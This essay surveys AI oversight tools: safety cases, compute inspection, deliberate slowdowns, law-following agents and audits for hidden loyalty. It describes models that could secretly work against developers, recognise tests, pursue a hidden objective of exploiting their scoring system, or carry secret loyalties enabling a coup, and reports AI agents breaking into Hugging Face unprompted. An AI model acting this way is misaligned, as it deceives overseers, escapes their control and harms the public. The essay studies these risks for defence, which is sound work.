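A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each, so a reviewer can look for the weakest part.

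*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The developer can show that the model isn't capable of causing one, that controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model will behave well despite being able to do great harm. For systems too advanced for people to judge, the developer might rely on AI advisers that it has already shown to be trustworthy.

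In its work at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims about whether a model might secretly work against its developer: training didn't encourage the model to do so, strong tests don't provoke it to, it hasn't tried to during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The strength of such a case depends on how the claims fit together. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true and the four are independent. If safety requires all of them, the case holds with a probability of

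0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

If any one of them would be enough, the chance that all four fail is

0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. The same evidence could therefore support a mediocre case or an excellent one. Real claims are rarely independent, either. A model that recognises tests could weaken the evidence for several of them at once.

A regulator could require a safety case before training as well as before release, so that the requirement also covers models a company never releases. A safety case is harder to write before training because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to predict the model's abilities from smaller models and say what it will check during training. The regulator might approve the first tenth of a training run and ask for new evidence before approving the rest.

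Outsiders have already reviewed arguments of this kind. For a pilot in October 2025, METR examined an Anthropic risk report using unpublished documents, written answers and interviews with employees. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample, questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked ways AI could substantially speed up AI research at an earlier stage.

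That review shows that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, but METR had no power to make Anthropic wait for a better argument. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has since described what it would want to examine, including a developer's internal incidents, whether training might hide evidence of worse misalignment, and whether the company's own agents could do serious harm undetected.

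Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, even though its makers and the defence ministry had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. A chief executive who has already decided to train a model could likewise commission a safety case that assumes the model is safe, so the reviewer must have the power to refuse approval. Amodei's November principles would give authorities that power over both training and release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

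### Checking the computing

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much equipment. Take the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

which is about 2.9 million days. A company with 30,000 such chips would finish in about 96 days and use tens of megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as a town.

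Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method for checking what the chips were used for, which counting them doesn't show. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of the training data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, match their saved records to the log, and rerun short pieces of the training to check the results. They would also need to know who owns the world's large collections of chips, which is feasible because only a few companies make the chips.

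Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a forbidden run and inspectors examined 300 of them, they would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested ways to prove which data a model was trained on and caught a wide variety of attempts to deceive the checker. They used models far smaller than today's frontier systems, so a trial on a large training run would be needed to show that the checks are practical at that scale.

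Inspecting how much computing AI companies use would require cooperation from developers, data centre owners, chip makers and governments. Inspections would give companies or countries a reason to hold back if only distrust of each other was stopping them. But a leader can refuse inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed in 1963 when they argued over how many nuclear inspections to allow, so a treaty or law would have to treat refusal as a breach. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the amount of computing alone whether a model was dangerous.

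### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Amodei took up the phrase in September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn from the ways today's models misbehave, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

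Under his plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The plan starts with embedded evaluators because they could check whether companies kept to the agreed pace. He warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle because it generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

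Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days between finishing a model and using it to improve its successor, which would slow AI development. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new model with help from the previous one. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 195 days at most, or by 63%. If AI assistance later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to as much as 105 days, or by 250%. However fast building became, at most about five generations a year could each help build the next (365 ÷ 75 ≈ 4.9). A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow but a large one if progress becomes extremely fast, which is when people would most need time to study the new model. The actual delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with older models.

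Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Mynavi News reports that during that time it won't use a new frontier model for research that makes the next one more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. In the example, two weeks would add at most 12% to a 120-day cycle. Anthropic has also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January 2027 and says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready. These measures are a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but Anthropic imposed them on itself and can lift them, just as it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

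### A model that refuses its owner

These tools all work best with a company that is at least somewhat willing to be checked. The harder case is a company whose leader wants power or profit at other people's expense and needs an obedient AI system to get it.

People who want to break the law on a large scale have usually needed many helpers, and some helpers refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, and officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. Replacing human helpers with obedient AI would remove this check.

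*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse orders that would break them. The law would give these agents duties without giving them the rights of people. The paper calls agents that will break the law for their masters "AI henchmen". The case for law-following agents is especially strong in government work, because an official who could replace subordinates who have doubts with henchmen would escape one of the ordinary limits on power.

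To build such an agent, developers would write the duty to obey the law into the rules that guide its training. They would then train it on situations where an order conflicts with the law and test whether it refuses during long, realistic tasks. Current models refuse many criminal requests. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone ordering them to, so developers can't yet rely on agents to obey the law even when their owners want them to.

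Training AI agents to follow the law has limits as a protection. Lawyers disagree about what the law requires, and an agent that refused whenever it doubted an action was legal would be useless in many jobs. A leader who controls the legislature could also make an abuse legal. The approach is therefore most useful where the law is clear and the leader doesn't yet control the institutions that make it. Even then, the developer can cheaply retrain its own model, so a leader who owns the weights can order staff to remove the refusals unless someone else can object.

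### Looking for hidden loyalty

A model could also refuse almost everyone and make an exception for one person. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a few people could seize power with AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to them, or more capable than anything their opponents can use. Secret loyalty is the hardest of these to notice, because the system would behave normally until it had a chance to help the people it was loyal to. If AI systems build their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on.

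The paper recommends rules that bar both a company's internal AI systems and its products from helping with a coup. It also recommends audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of powerful capabilities, so that no small group has sole use of them. An auditor could search the training data for material that teaches a secret loyalty and use interpretability tools to look for one inside the model. She could also give the model the same questionable order in different people's names. If it complied 90 times out of 100 for the chief executive and 5 times out of 100 for anyone else, that would be strong evidence of a secret loyalty. If it treated everyone alike, the result would apply only to situations similar to her tests.

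Researchers at Anthropic tested how well audits work by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). The aim was to exploit errors in the system that scored the model's answers. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

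This is one experiment on one artificial aim, and a carefully hidden loyalty could be harder to find. Still, it suggests that access matters a great deal, because an evaluator who can see only what the public sees may have little chance of finding a loyalty hidden by a leader who controls the training.

### An order to remove the refusal

The following invented case puts these tools together.

> A company's new model refuses illegal orders from anyone. Three weeks before release, the chief executive tells a small team to retrain it so that it obeys her. She says the refusals annoy customers.

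People outside her management could find out in several ways.

| Who could notice | By what evidence | With what power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic | Training records, different answers from the old and new versions, conversations with staff | Publish a finding, but not stop the release |
| Assessors hired to answer one question | The same evidence, if it falls within their agreed scope | Publish within the terms of the agreement |
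| Government testers | Fewer refusals in tests before release | Warn the company and other officials |
| Independent directors or trustees | A complaint from staff, a risk report or an outside review | Withhold approval or replace the chief executive, if the company's rules allow it |
| A state attorney general | A whistleblower, or a published safety policy that the company no longer follows | Demand documents, sue and ask a court for an order |
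| A large customer, such as a government department | Its own tests before purchase | Refuse to buy or cancel the contract |
| A rival developer | Tests on the released model | Publish the results |

Rivals OpenAI and Anthropic did this kind of testing in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. Testing public models would come too late in this case, and it would reveal nothing about a version the chief executive kept for herself.

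The embedded evaluators will probably notice first, but they can only publish. The attorney general has real power but may need months. California sued OpenAI in November over July's attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", which he will have to prove in court. The directors could act within three weeks if somebody told them and they were willing to confront her, but they might owe her their seats.

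Adding evaluators may help little if only one person can halt a release. If three evaluators each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the change, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one noticed. If the person able to halt the release had a 50% chance of doing so once informed, the chance of stopping it would be about 44%. A fourth evaluator would raise this to only about 47%.

Letting the evaluators report directly to someone with authority would probably help more. Anthropic's October draft bill would have let them do this for imminent dangers, but a model that has stopped refusing its owner might not count as one, since nothing has happened yet. A rule for this case would have to list the removal of such a safeguard as a reason to delay release until an outsider has examined the model.

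Her staff are another check, because she still needs a few people to do the retraining and any of them could refuse or complain. She could bypass her staff if AI agents did the work. Law-following agents might refuse too, but only if removing the safeguard was illegal, which in most places it isn't.

### When nobody requires the tool

Sceptics can object that all of these tools depend on an institution willing to demand them. Anthropic's evaluators have access because Anthropic invited them, inspectors need permission to enter a data centre, and the chief executive in the example can remove the refusal unless someone with authority stops her. Some people who work on the tools support this objection. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, states that better methods are "not enough without stronger incentives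 and accountability mechanisms". Stephen Casper, who doubts the value of more alignment research, was one of its lead writers.

The usual reply is that institutions can't usefully require something that isn't yet technically possible. A legislature could order companies to prove that their models have no hidden loyalties, but this would achieve little until auditors had a reliable way to look for them. Embedded evaluation is an example of a tool that can make a demand more realistic. When METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October, they showed that a frontier developer could give outsiders something close to an employee's access. A month later, critics could compare OpenAI's terms with an arrangement already in use, which made it harder to argue that broader access was impossible.

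Amodei thinks competition can sometimes substitute for a law. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz calls this "a cool dynamic" in his December critique, but he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate and thinks the company's example also encourages others to race. Recruitment would have the least influence on a leader who doesn't care what safety-minded candidates think.

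The reply is strongest for tools that are still missing or unreliable, such as audits for secret loyalty and checks on large training runs. It is much weaker for embedded evaluation at OpenAI, where Altman had already promised employee-like access and capable evaluators were available. Letting them read the company's internal messages or check whether it keeps its commitments required no new tools.
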